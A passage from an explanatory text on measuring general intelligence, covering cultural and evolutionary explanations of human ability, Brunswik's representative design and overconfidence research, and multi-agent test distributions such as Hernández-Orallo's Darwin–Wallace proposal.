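This objection defeats Kanazawa's argument but doesn't rule out the ability he described. Everyone might have inherited a mechanism for dealing with new problems, and if it worked equally well in everyone, it would add nothing to g. Kaufman and colleagues accept the distinction between mechanisms and differences, but argue that if a mental process contributes to an ability, people in whom it works better should have more of that ability. If so, their results support shared reasoning processes, though they don't show what those processes evolved for.

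Nobody knows which ancestral conditions made general reasoning worthwhile. *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* lists large groups, cooked meat, long childhoods, teaching and dexterous fingers among the candidates. It also warns against assuming that such conditions are common because our ancestors met them. Anyone able to ask how common they are must belong to a species that evolved general intelligence, however unlikely that was.

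### Knowledge that builds up over generations

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich give less credit to individual brains. They argue that people succeed in new environments because they learn from one another and improve on what they learn. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* explains that many people of modest intelligence can produce solutions no single genius could invent, by choosing and adjusting ideas over generations. Even paper clips and dinner forks went through a series of worse designs.

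Henrich's example is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Extensive soaking and toasting make it edible. Someone who cut the process short might not notice the remaining cyanide, because amounts too small to taste can still do serious harm over the years. Clever experimenting could therefore leave people worse off than following tradition.

If this explanation is right, the first people to enter a new environment should do badly and their descendants should do better. Newcomers who can learn from locals should also do better than those who can't.

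Herrmann and colleagues compared young children with apes and found that the children did better than the chimpanzees only on the social tasks. This fits the cultural account. If culture came first, we would expect children to have an early lead in learning from others but not in handling objects. But the children were only two and a half, and their physical reasoning might have surpassed the chimpanzees' later as their brains matured, with or without culture.

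The board game Go shows that the need for culture depends on the learner as well as the task. Yudkowsky observes that even the most talented person, working the game out alone, couldn't beat a good professional. Human players learn from records of earlier games and from stronger opponents. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself without using any human games, surpassed all human players in three days. A professional's score at Go therefore partly reflects what generations of other players learned.

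Culture may itself be a product of ancestral conditions. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, trace it to how hunter-gatherers live, moving often between camps and cooperating closely with people who aren't relatives. In their view, the mental abilities behind teaching and accurate copying are adaptations to this social life.

### Old structure in new environments

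New environments may also have a lot in common with old ones. An aircraft is new, but gravity still pulls it down and solid objects still block its path. LibreTexts' *Cognition Intelligence and Language as Psychological Adaptations* suggests that evolution may have built some universal, recurring relations of this kind into the brain, and that general intelligence may partly consist of them.

This explanation is hard to refute if people look for the shared structure only after seeing who succeeded, since any two environments have something in common. A fair test has to name the structure in advance. Kumar and colleagues did this in their tile experiment, where only one of the two sets of boards followed simple rules. The game was equally new to everyone, and people did better on the boards that followed rules. Equally good results on both sets would have counted against the explanation. The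 experiment can't show whether the players inherited a readiness for lines and branches or learned it.

### Environments that people redesign

People also change new environments until they can cope with them. Chollet gives multiplying two ten-digit numbers as an example of a task that exceeds human working memory. With pencil and paper, the usual school method breaks the problem into 100 products of single digits and some additions, and the person writes down the intermediate results instead of having to remember them. A cockpit similarly turns the control of an aircraft into movements of a few levers and pedals that suit human hands and feet.

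If redesign explains human success, removing the helpful design should hurt performance. It did in the video game experiments by Dubey and colleagues, in which people took more than ten times as long to finish without the familiar visual cues. But many people still finished, so good design can't fully explain their success.

### What this means for the weights of a test

Suppose a designer somehow learned how often each situation arose in ancestral life and how much it mattered, and weighted a test accordingly. The test would favour humans because natural selection improved human performance most in situations where a better response had the greatest effect on survival and reproduction, and the test would give those situations the most weight.

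A person might score 0.9 on tasks like finding the way home and 0.3 on tasks like keeping track of twenty quantities at once, while a program scores 0.6 on both. If the first kind of task has 90% of the weight, the person's overall score is 0.84 and the program's is 0.60. Reversing the weights lowers the person's score to 0.36 and leaves the program's unchanged. The first weighting, which favors the tasks human ancestors faced, would suit a test of how well a machine would cope with the life of an early human, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether the person or the program is more intelligent in general.

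A test that weighted tasks by how often they occur in a modern city would favour the people the city was built for. Most stairs, printed forms and telephone menus suit adults who can walk, read and hear. The test would put a blind person or a skilled forager from a remote community at a disadvantage, much as Binet's verbal tests disadvantaged deaf people. Modern life can also favour machines over people, because many payment and booking systems exchange data with other programs, and an agent that can use those connections directly avoids the screens and buttons that people need.

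Chollet defends a bias towards humans, arguing that every measure of intelligence needs a defined range of tasks and that tasks relevant to humans are the only range we can currently study meaningfully. His ARC puzzles, the forerunners of the interactive ARC-AGI-3, are meant to be new to whoever takes them, but their structure is deliberately old because they rely on knowledge that he considers close to what humans are born with. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test based on such a narrow definition may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

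A designer who wants to test how an agent copes with new structure would have to include tasks that people do badly. Human intelligence tests leave out tasks that nobody can do because, as Chollet says, including them would be pointless. But a packing puzzle in four dimensions could still distinguish between two machines, even though it may not help us judge which of two people is more intelligent.

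## Sampling test situations from a defined population

Psychologists who want to draw conclusions about people in general know they have to test a sample of people, but they seldom choose the test situations as carefully. In the 1940s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik called this a "double standard". He argued that researchers can generalise a result to other situations only if they have sampled situations too.

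Suppose a study tests whether men are more courteous to women than to men by having 200 men meet the same actress and the same actor. The sample of men is large, but it includes only one woman and one man for them to meet. If the actress happens to be unusually friendly, adding another 200 men won't correct the result.

### One person in 180 situations

Psychologists in Brunswik's day usually changed one or two things at a time and held everything else constant. In a typical experiment, observers judged the lengths of lines that were all the same distance away. A longer line also casts a longer image on the retina, so the experiment couldn't show whether observers were responding to the length of the line or of its image. Combining every length with every distance equally often would separate the two, but the same approach with other variables can create combinations that are rare or impossible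 outside the laboratory. Brunswik complained that researchers had little way to tell whether an experiment was "a bearded lady at the fringes of reality" or typical of life.

His own study of how people judge size, published in 1944, took place outside the laboratory. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes how an experimenter accompanied a student through her daily routine over four weeks and stopped her at random intervals to estimate the size of whatever she happened to be looking at. The experimenter also estimated its size, then measured its true size, its distance and the size of the image it projected. They did this in 180 situations.

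Johanna Goldsmith, a graduate student in psychology, estimated the sizes of objects when interrupted during her daily life. Hoffrage and Hertwig (2006), in *Which world should be represented in representative design?*, picture her on the Berkeley campus, pointing to a second-floor window and guessing its size as three and a half feet. Other interruptions came on the street, in the laboratory and at home. Sizes and distances therefore varied together as they normally did for her, and the correlation between her estimates and the true sizes would show how well she judged size in those conditions.

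Brunswik tested one person in 180 situations, whereas experiments usually test many people in a few situations. His results could support conclusions about the range of situations in Goldsmith's life, but they couldn't show whether other people judge size as well as she did. The sample of situations also had limits, because sampling at random moments picks up long activities more often than short ones, and Goldsmith herself picked the object that stood out most. Brunswik acknowledged that the sample might not perfectly represent life, but he thought it did so better than any laboratory design could.

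Brunswik called this approach *representative design*. Researchers either draw test situations at random from the environment they want to generalise to, or construct situations that preserve its statistical properties. Brunswik preferred random sampling. He considered quotas and similar methods a "primitive type of coverage", and recognised that researchers could rarely test every situation in the population.

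His student Kenneth Hammond developed the option of constructing situations. In a 1987 study, Hammond and three colleagues asked 21 highway engineers to judge the safety of 40 highways from ten features, such as lane width. The engineers saw the highways on film or as graphs and formulas, but the researchers had taken the features from official records and videotapes. Wide lanes therefore appeared with other features as often as they did on the real roads.

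### Two meanings of "ecological validity"

Brunswik used *ecological validity* to mean how well a cue predicts something else in a particular environment, and he measured it with a correlation. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting used a percentage instead in *Probabilistic Mental Models* (1991). Among the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, they looked at pairs in which only one city had a football team in the top division. The city with the team was larger in 91% of these pairs, so having a team had an ecological validity of 0.91 as a cue to size.

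Many psychologists now use "ecological validity" to mean that an experiment resembles everyday life or that its results hold outside the laboratory. Dhami and colleagues regret this, because it confuses a property of a cue with a property of a study. A printed list of city pairs doesn't look much like daily life, but if the pairs are drawn at random from real cities, football teams will predict city size about as well in the test as they do among those cities. A film shot in real streets would look more lifelike, but it would misrepresent the value of the cue if its makers picked mostly small cities with good teams.

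### How the choice of questions creates overconfidence

Psychologists have often asked people two-choice questions and how sure they were of each answer, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. People are *overconfident* if their average confidence is higher than the percentage they get right. By the 1980s, many researchers regarded overconfidence as a stable flaw in human judgement.

Gigerenzer and his colleagues suspected that the choice of questions made people look overconfident. They proposed that someone who doesn't know which of two cities is larger looks for a cue, such as whether a city has a football team, and bases their confidence on how reliable that cue usually is. This works well for ordinary pairs of cities, but quiz writers like questions in which the obvious cue misleads. For example, almost everyone asked whether New York or Rome is farther north wrongly answers New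 York. Such questions lower the number of correct answers without lowering confidence.

To test this, the researchers drew 25 of the 65 cities at random and asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The same students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study.

| | Correct answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
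|---|---|---|---|
| 300 questions on randomly drawn cities | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 |
| 50 general-knowledge questions | 52.9% | 66.7% | 13.8 |

The students' overconfidence disappeared when the questions came from a random draw. Warning half of them about overconfidence beforehand had no detectable effect on their confidence.

The two sets also differed in subject matter, so Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 of the city questions that were as difficult as the general-knowledge questions. The overconfidence returned, which shows that subject matter wasn't responsible for the difference between the sets. The result is weaker evidence about how people reason, because selecting questions that people often got wrong lowers accuracy more than confidence.

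After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had answered correctly. On average, their estimates were about one too low on the general-knowledge questions and about nine too low on the city questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain that students estimate their total from their experience of similar tests, which usually contain tricky questions. The randomly drawn city questions were easier than those tests, so the students underestimated their scores.

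### How much overconfidence survives random sampling

In a second experiment, Gigerenzer and colleagues tested 97 other students with a new sample of 21 cities. This time the students were slightly overconfident on the city questions, by 1.8 points when they used the same scale as before and by 3.7 points when the scale started at 0%. The first figure could easily be due to chance, but the second is three times its standard error. On the selected questions, overconfidence was 16.4 and 14.4 points, respectively.

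The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky offered another explanation in 1992. People tend to be more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, and the randomly chosen city questions were easier than the general-knowledge ones. Griffin and Tversky asked about American states and found overconfidence on topics where people answered between 49% and 68% of the questions correctly. Harvey (1997) also concluded that some overconfidence remained after researchers had dealt with unrepresentative questions.

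Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, compared the two explanations by collecting 95 independent data sets with selected questions and 35 with questions drawn at random from a defined population. Average confidence was 73% for both kinds, but people got 64% of the selected questions right and 72% of the random ones. Average overconfidence was therefore 9 points for selected questions and 1 point for random ones.

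Among question sets of equal difficulty, in which people got about 65% right, overconfidence was 10 points in 29 selected sets and 5 points in 12 random ones. Difficulty therefore can't explain the whole effect of selection, but on hard questions about half of the overconfidence remained with random sampling.

Juslin and colleagues attribute much of the remaining overconfidence to measurement. If people get only half the questions right on a scale that starts at 50%, they can appear overconfident but never underconfident. An unlucky draw of questions also lowers accuracy and so raises measured overconfidence. After correcting 17 of their own random data sets for both problems, they predicted only 3 points of overconfidence when people get half the questions right. They advise caution about this figure because each correction relies on assumptions.

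The studies also differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Juslin and colleagues counted a set as selected unless the paper clearly described a random draw. Some of those sets may have been representative, in which case the true effect of selection would be larger than 8 points.

The results also apply only to questions with two possible answers. Hansson, Juslin and Winman, in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, report that people can be fairly realistic when they judge probabilities but are extremely overconfident when they give a range that should contain the right answer. Drawing the questions at random can't remove this overconfidence, because it comes from the way people have to answer.

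### Drawing the sample and reporting what is missing

To draw a representative test, the designer names the population, lists its members, draws from the list at random and reports anything that couldn't be sampled. The city study had a complete list. The researchers drew cities instead of pairs, which still gave each of the 2,080 possible pairs the same chance of being included. But the 300 questions weren't independent. Each city drawn appeared in 24 of them, so a serious mistake by the students about one city could affect 24 answers.

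Most populations have no complete list, so designers must approximate one. Brunswik sampled random moments, and Anderson and Schooler used headlines, family speech and e-mail in place of all the demands on a person's memory. For office work, the list might be last year's completed jobs, which would leave out jobs that people gave up on.

Missing situations can matter as much as the ones in the sample. Suppose a researcher draws 200 moments but can't interrupt the subject in 20 of them because the subject is driving. If the subject averages 0.80 out of 1 in the other 180, the average over all 200 could be from 0.72 to 0.82, depending on how the subject would have scored while driving. A reader can work out this range only if the researcher reports the missing 20.

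Designers also remove situations deliberately, and often drop easy items to save time. In an invented example, a population of 1,000 tasks has three levels of difficulty.

| | Number of tasks | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 95% | 80% |
| Medium | 300 | 70% | 75% |
| Hard | 100 | 30% | 40% |
| All tasks | 1,000 | 81% | 74.5% |
| Without the easy tasks | 400 | 60% | 66% |

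Removing the easy tasks lowers A's average by 21 points and puts B ahead. A fails at 19% of the work, but the filtered test would put its failure rate at 40%. To save time without this distortion, the designer can keep a random sample of perhaps 30 easy tasks and reweight the results so that those tasks still count for 60% of the average.

### Which population?

Any situation belongs to many populations, and random sampling doesn't determine which one a designer should use. This is the *reference-class problem*, which Hoffrage and Hertwig call a key conceptual difficulty for representative design. Brunswik conceded that his study of size had no precisely defined population.

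The city questions could have come from all the cities in Europe, or from every German town with more than 10,000 people. Only 18 teams play in the top football division, so few pairs of those towns would have included one with a team, and the students would have had to rely on other cues. A list gives each city equal weight, although students in Konstanz probably have more reason to think about Munich than about Solingen. Sampling the comparisons people actually make would produce a different test. The near-zero overconfidence in the first experiment is therefore a result about large West German cities, weighted equally.

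Hand-picked questions also represent some population, but nobody can say which one. A designer who names a population at least lets critics propose another and repeat the test. If the result stays the same across several reasonable populations, the choice between them matters less.

Koriat (2018) warns that a representative sample can also mislead, because reality itself may be biased with respect to the question under study. He studies whether people can tell their true beliefs from their false ones. Suppose that people are most confident in beliefs that most others share, and that the majority is right about 90% of everyday matters. In a representative sample, confidence would then seem to depend on whether a belief is true. To find out that it depends on popularity instead, a researcher would have to include many more questions on which the majority is wrong than such a sample would contain.

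### Separating causes

The same difficulty arises whenever researchers want to know why people succeed or fail, because several possible causes often occur together in real situations. Brunswik proposed leaving them together in the study and separating them afterwards with statistics, which becomes difficult when two causes almost always occur together.

In a 1975 study that Dhami and colleagues describe, for example, 18 San Diego judges set bail in invented cases that mixed four facts in every combination. Three of the facts had a significant effect on bail. In 105 real hearings before five of the same judges, only one of the facts did. The judges may have behaved differently in court, or the facts may have occurred together so often in real cases that the analysis couldn't separate their effects.

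Seven livestock experts likewise seemed to use nine to eleven features to judge invented pigs but fewer than three to judge pigs in photographs. But there were only eight photographs, too few for a statistical analysis to pick out many features. Dhami and colleagues found mixed results across nine such comparisons and drew no firm conclusion about whether representative cases change how people appear to weigh information. Studies of overconfidence provide much clearer evidence.

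They recommend using both kinds of design, and cite a 1999 experiment in which people chose the most profitable of four companies. Jörg Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage wanted to know which of eight strategies people were using. When they drew the companies at random, the strategies made the same prediction 92% of the time on average, and each correctly predicted between 79% and 83% of people's choices. The researchers then picked companies on which the strategies disagreed. The strategies now predicted between 33% and 66% of the choices, which made it much easier to tell which ones people were using. But these results alone would have made the strategies look like poor descriptions of how people usually choose.

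### Rare situations

Random samples contain few rare situations. If something happens in one moment out of every 1,000, a sample of 180 moments like Brunswik's has an 84% chance of missing it. The researcher would need about 3,000 moments for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Dhami and colleagues give an example from research on group decisions. To study how groups share information, psychologists use cases in which someone who knew everything the members know would make a choice that no member would make alone. In a simulation of 300,000 randomly generated cases, only 456 (about 0.15%) were of this kind. A researcher would have to draw about 6,600 cases at random to expect ten of them.

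Designers who can recognise rare situations in advance can include more of them in the test, then reweight the results to match how often each kind occurs. This doesn't help with situations that nobody thought of. Designers may also want a rare situation to count for more than its frequency if a mistake there would be disastrous.

### How seldom researchers follow the method

*The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics* (Hogarth, 2005) describes representative design as a high methodological standard, and even its supporters have rarely met it. Dhami and colleagues reviewed 143 studies, published up to 1999, of how people such as doctors and managers weigh information. In 74 of them, the researchers cited Brunswik or his followers. Only 32 of those 74 used real cases. In twelve of the 32, the researchers drew the cases at random, and in another twelve they didn't explain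 how they had chosen them.

The other 42 studies used invented cases. In 33 of these, the researchers combined the features in every possible way, which removes any natural connection between them, and none of the 33 discarded unrealistic combinations. Only three studies preserved the way the features occurred together.

This is partly because following someone around for four weeks takes much longer than handing out a questionnaire. The usual statistical methods also work best when the features of a case are unrelated. But many psychologists may never have heard of representative design. Dhami and colleagues checked 43 textbooks on research methods and found that nearly all stressed the need for a representative sample of people. Seven also mentioned sampling situations or materials, and one explained representative design.

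## Environments that contain other evolved agents: the Darwin–Wallace distribution

If testers generate environments from short random programs, hardly any will contain another agent that could compete with the agent being tested or help it. In 2011, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a different distribution, in which every environment contains other agents, and agents that earn more reward become more common. They called it the *Darwin–Wallace distribution*, after Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who independently discovered natural selection.

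### Why short programs rarely contain other agents

The description of a game with a capable opponent usually has to cover the opponent as well as the game. Under the universal distribution, an opponent that adds 5,000 bits to the description divides the environment's weight by 2^5,000, a number with about 1,500 digits. Alexander, in *Extended subdomains*, gives the example of Atari games, whose computer-controlled characters follow simple scripts. An intelligent character would be far more complex than the game around it, and a randomly written script would almost never produce one.

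A short program might produce intelligent life without describing it, by running simple physical laws for long enough. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept that some environments would contain life, but say that such environments have almost zero probability for many reference machines. They don't calculate this probability, and the universal distribution ignores running time, so their claim is less certain in theory than it sounds. The uncertainty hardly matters in practice, because no tester can wait for life to evolve during a test.

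Other agents can change a task without changing its surroundings. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe a predator that tries to guess where its prey will go while the prey tries to guess where the predator will look. Whichever predicts better has the advantage, so each one's problem gets harder when the other improves. If both could model any possible behaviour, they might never finish deciding what to do. This kind of prediction requires a mental model of the other animal, so an anteater's inborn routine for finding ants wouldn't count.

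### How the distribution works

The designer starts with a *base environment*, which takes an action from every agent and gives each one an observation and a reward between −1 and 1. All the agents have the same possible actions and observations, and the environment must treat them alike. The designer draws this environment at random, using the weights 2^(−K), which favor simpler environments.

The designer then draws m agents, also weighted by simplicity, though possibly with a different reference machine. The weight of the combination is the product of the weights of its parts. A 10-bit environment with one 5-bit agent and one 8-bit agent has a weight of 2^(−23), or about one in 8.4 million. Multiplying the weights treats agents and environments as independent, which they aren't in nature, but it lets researchers analyse them separately.

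Once the agents start acting, each has an average reward R over the steps so far. After each step, it dies with probability

d(R) = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε

where δ determines how much rewards affect survival and ε is a small risk that all agents share. If δ is 0.1, ε is 0.01 and an agent's average reward stays constant, the formula gives these results:

| Average reward | Chance of dying at each step | Average lifetime in steps |
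|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 0 | 0.06 | 17 |
| −0.6 | 0.09 | 11 |
| −1 | 0.11 | 9 |

After 50 steps, about 36% of the agents that average 0.8 are still alive, compared with fewer than 1% of those that average −0.6. A new agent replaces each one that dies.

The base environment can change too. At each step, a new one replaces it with probability c, while the agents stay. If c is 0.01, this happens about once every 100 steps.

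The *degree* of the distribution, i, is the number of selection steps that have run. At degree 0, the agents have their original simplicity weights. At higher degrees, agents that tend to survive have more weight. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare this to the probability of finding a mammal on Earth, which is much higher now than it was in the Precambrian. To measure intelligence, a designer would average the subject's rewards as before, but use the weights at a chosen degree instead of the universal distribution.

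### Selection without inheritance

Despite its name, the Darwin–Wallace distribution leaves out most of biological evolution. Its agents don't reproduce, inherit traits or mutate, and they all have the same body. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted an agent's frequency to reflect its behaviour. In nature it often doesn't, since bacteria and cockroaches outnumber people without being individually more adaptable. The researchers call the result a "distribution of mind forms".

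In the Darwin–Wallace distribution, environments are also replaced often, to favour agents that can deal with other agents in many settings. An agent that had memorised the best route through one maze would do well for as long as that maze lasted, even if it could do nothing else.

Without inheritance, how much selection can achieve depends on how replacements are drawn. The 2011 paper lets designers draw them using either the original simplicity weights or the weights that selection has produced so far.

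With the original weights, selection soon reaches a limit. Suppose one new agent in 100 would average a reward of 0.8 and the others −0.6, with δ and ε as above. The good agents live about 4.5 times as long, so their share of the population rises from 1% to about 4% and stays there. Even a perfect agent lives only 11 times as long as the worst one. This advantage offsets only three or four extra bits of description, so an agent that needed 100 extra bits would remain extremely rare at every degree.

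*On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes drawing replacements from the updated weights, which lets the gains accumulate much as reproduction would. In the same example, the odds of drawing a good agent would rise by about 7% per step, enough to overcome a 100-bit handicap in about 1,000 steps. But this works only with exact probabilities. A simulation with a million agents would almost certainly never contain an agent that started with that handicap, and without mutation it couldn't develop one from something simpler.

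These calculations assume that an agent earns the same reward regardless of which other agents are present. In a real social environment, its rewards would change as the population changed, which could speed up selection or reverse it.

### Using agents that have passed a test

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose building a test through artificial selection, rather than running this process from the beginning with natural selection. Testers put a group of agents of unknown ability into a variety of environments and measure their average rewards. They usually keep the best agents, remove the worst and add some new ones. Agents that have proved their ability at one level then populate the tests for the next.

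Testers can include AI programs that already exist, so they don't have to wait for a capable agent to appear by chance. They can encourage competition by letting agents use up rewards, or leave the rewards in place so that others can share them. The method needs no human language, unlike the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation. In principle, the levels could continue beyond human ability, because each new level depends on the agents that passed the last one.

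Alexander calls the 2011 proposal "not very practical". If testers generate the other agents completely at random, almost none will be intelligent. If they have a method that often generates intelligent ones, they have already nearly solved the problem of building general AI. This is a strong objection to drawing agents from the original simplicity weights, but a weaker one to using existing programs. But existing programs reflect the habits of the people who made them, so the test would be less independent of our species.

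Certification can also preserve early mistakes. If a narrow trick wins at the first level, agents that use it will fill the second level, and agents that exploit that trick will do well on the second test. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recognise that a highly intelligent agent could score below a less intelligent one at a low level, but they expect that testers could reintroduce it later, when it might do better. That would correct one agent's ranking, but the rest of the population would still have spent several levels adapting to the wrong test.

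### Six programs in nine cells

In their 2012 experiments, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested several agents together. They used nine-cell versions of the networks from the earlier comparison of humans and Q-learning, in which Good leaves positive rewards and Evil leaves negative ones. They changed the rules so that Good and Evil avoided occupied cells and agents sharing a cell split its reward. Each experiment used 100 environments.

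Four of the six programs had also appeared in Insa Cabrera's thesis: Q-learning, the random agent, the oracle and the *follower*, a rule-following program that chased Good. The two new ones, SARSA and QV-learning, are related to Q-learning and, like it, learn from experience.

| Agents in the environment | Results |
|---|---|
| Each program alone | After 10,000 steps, the follower averaged slightly above 0.5 and the three learners were getting close to it. The random agent averaged 0. |
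| All six, competing | The learners did about as badly as the random agent, which fell slightly below 0. The oracle and the follower did much better. |
| Three learners and the random agent, competing | No learner reached 0.02 in 10,000 steps. |
| Three learners, competing | After 100,000 steps, Q-learning and SARSA were near 0.2 and QV-learning was near 0.1. |

The scores would have fallen somewhat even if the programs had played just as well, because they were sharing a limited amount of reward. If six agents together earned 1 per step, an equal share would be 0.167. The other agents took most of the positive rewards and left the random agent with the negative ones, so its score fell below 0 and the test was no longer balanced.

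As in the thesis, the extra agents made the learners' tables much larger, and even an agent that moves at random has this effect. Sharing doesn't explain why the learners collapsed, since the follower still collected rewards.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also made the programs cooperate by giving each one the average of all the agents' rewards. With the random agent present, the three learners did worse than in competition, because an agent's reward could fall after a good move if the others had done badly. Without the random agent, the learners did slightly better than in competition, and SARSA gained the most.

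In a final experiment, two Q-learning agents competed against two SARSA agents. The teams did about equally well, but within each team one agent usually averaged around 0.13 and the other stayed close to 0.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded from these results that adding other agents, even unintelligent ones, makes a test much harder. They suggested that the Darwin–Wallace distribution might therefore become demanding after only one generation. The experiments support the first conclusion, at least for programs that learn with tables, but they are poor evidence about the distribution because the researchers chose the six programs by hand and never ran the selection process.

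The experiments also don't show that the extra difficulty was social, because several meaningless moving objects would have enlarged the learners' tables in much the same way. The researchers had tuned the learners' settings for environments without competitors, and they didn't try programs that can treat similar situations alike. They guessed that people would cope with the extra agents where the learners had failed, and said that repeating the human comparison would be extremely informative. If people did do better, the difference might be due more to the weakness of tables than to human social ability.

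### Which agents would survive?

The 2012 results also suggest that selection could favour fixed routines over learning. The follower beat all three learners in the six-agent competition although it learned nothing. If rewards had determined survival, the follower would have become more common and the learners rarer.

The survival settings could make this worse. With δ at 0.1 and ε at 0.01, an agent that earns 0 while learning lives for about 17 steps. Q-learning needed about 10,000 steps to approach the follower's score, even when alone. If δ and ε were both a thousand times smaller, the same agent would live for nearly 17,000 steps and might have time to learn. c matters too, because knowing an environment helps little if it is about to disappear.

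A designer must also choose the number of agents, the degree, the rules for replacing agents and the reference machines. The dependence on a reference machine is worse here because agents need one as well as environments. A machine built like Hibbard's could give half the agent weight to one peculiar program, and about half the starting agents in every test would then be copies of it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal gives infinitely many definitions of intelligence and that the distribution is uncomputable. Using simplicity measures that also count running time would make it computable, but calculating it would still take far too long.

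Even with good settings, the Darwin–Wallace distribution guarantees only that other agents are present, and they might never develop a rich social life. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues themselves note that evolution in artificial worlds tends to stagnate. The base environments will generally be very simple, so a short routine might collect nearly all the available reward. More complicated agents would then have no advantage, however long selection continued.

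### Scores that depend on the company

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, accept that social intelligence is relative to the other agents and to the subject's role among them. Lions, for example, are good at predicting where zebras will run but may be less good with other prey. Capable agents make the test harder as opponents and may make it easier as partners. The paper's definition therefore includes the choice and weighting of agents as well as the choice of environments.

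This dependence can give identical agents very different scores. Suppose the surviving agents in one simulation always keep left when they meet, while those in another always keep right. A newcomer that always keeps left would do perfectly in the first population and repeatedly collide with agents in the second, even though both simulations used the same values of δ, ε, c, m and i. Averaging over many simulations would reduce the effect of such chance differences, but it would also favour agents that can adjust to either custom.

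Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue in *Extended Intelligence* that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, which includes other agents and tools such as language. They don't attribute it to the agent alone because an agent's performance usually changes with its context. If this view is right, a tester could still compare two agents in the same population, or over the same weighted set of populations, but the result wouldn't measure a level of intelligence that each agent has in every context.

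Adding other agents to a test doesn't by itself make it social. The 2012 paper points out that an agent might react to the subject no more than a stone would. For a test to be social, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo require, among other things, that the other agents influence what the subject does and the rewards it gets. They also doubt that the Darwin–Wallace distribution leads easily to a definition of social intelligence or a way to build tests. Agents selected for high rewards may have obtained them without interacting with each other.

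The best choice of other agents for a test also depends on its purpose. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, observe that judging a player in many sports requires suitable team-mates and opponents, and that good tournaments are largely designed to reveal as much as possible about the players. A chess master's games against beginners reveal little because the result is nearly certain. But a test made up of close contests would be unrealistic for an agent that will mostly meet beginners.

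### Meeting unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can do well by learning one another's habits, so testers have to pair them with unfamiliar partners to find out whether their abilities extend further. *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020) studied agents with simulated bodies that learned to communicate without words. Communication with new partners was "more brittle than one might hope", even though the agents' shared physical surroundings should in theory have helped them develop signals that new partners could understand.

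DeepMind's Melting Pot, released in 2021, is a large collection of tests of this kind. Developers first train a group of agents together in a multiplayer world. Testers then place some of them among unfamiliar agents and measure the average reward of the agents under test. These agents are the majority in some tests and visitors to an established population in others. DeepMind trained the unfamiliar agents with reinforcement learning, so it didn't have to write every agent's behaviour by hand.

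Melting Pot avoids waiting for simple programs to become socially capable. But its creators chose the worlds, training goals and companions, so its average score measures performance among the agents they selected. Melting Pot can show that a group relies too much on its own habits, but it doesn't provide the neutral population that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues were looking for.

Alexander proposes that the test simulate the subject and use the copy as the subject's partner or opponent. An Atari game with a built-in intelligent partner would need a very long program. A game that pairs the subject with a copy of itself needs a program only slightly longer than the original, however intelligent the subject is. Alexander proves a general version of this result and argues that using copies avoids favouring any type of agent. He suggests that judging a Martian by how well it raised a human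 baby would be arbitrary, and that judging it by how well it raised a young version of itself would be fairer.

Playing an agent against an exact copy of itself doesn't measure its skill in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides have equal chances, because every agent would average 0. Cooperation with a copy can also be too easy. If two partners must meet at one of two doors, an agent that always goes left will always find its copy, but it may never find a different agent that goes right.

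Alexander replies that copies can have different experience. In one of his examples, which needs only about 10 or 20 lines of code, the subject plays rock-paper-scissors against a copy that trains twice after every move. The extra training makes the opponent less predictable, but its strength still depends on the subject's, so different subjects' scores don't measure success against the same opposition. The method also requires a copy of the subject that the test can run. Alexander says this would be virtually impossible for a human, so the method is unsuitable for comparing people with machines.

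### Goertzel's communication-based weighting

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a social alternative to the universal distribution before the Darwin–Wallace paper appeared. In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009), he still gives more weight to simple goals and environments, but counts something as simple if it is easy to communicate within a community of agents that have bodies. He calls this weighting the *embodied communication prior*, and wanted it to be neither too mathematically general nor too dependent on humans.

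Tying a knot shows how the two kinds of simplicity can differ. A program that specified every movement of the rope might be very long, but one person can teach the knot to another in a few seconds by demonstration. Goertzel's weighting would favour such a task much more than the universal distribution would.

Drawing environments according to how easily they can be communicated wouldn't guarantee that the test contains other agents. For example, the task of walking across an empty field is easy to describe to a neighbour but involves no one else. The Darwin–Wallace distribution guarantees other agents but still measures the simplicity of agents and environments in bits. A designer could combine the two proposals by drawing agents and environments according to how easily a community could communicate them, and then letting selection change the agents' weights.

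Goertzel's proposal still requires a choice of community. Honeybees can tell each other the direction and distance of flowers, but they can't explain the rules of a card game. People can do both. A community of bees and a community of people would therefore give the same tasks different weights, much as two reference machines can. Choosing a human community would make the weighting more useful for predicting how agents would cope with human life, but it would also introduce the human bias that Goertzel wanted to limit.

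## Using human games and designed worlds as the test population

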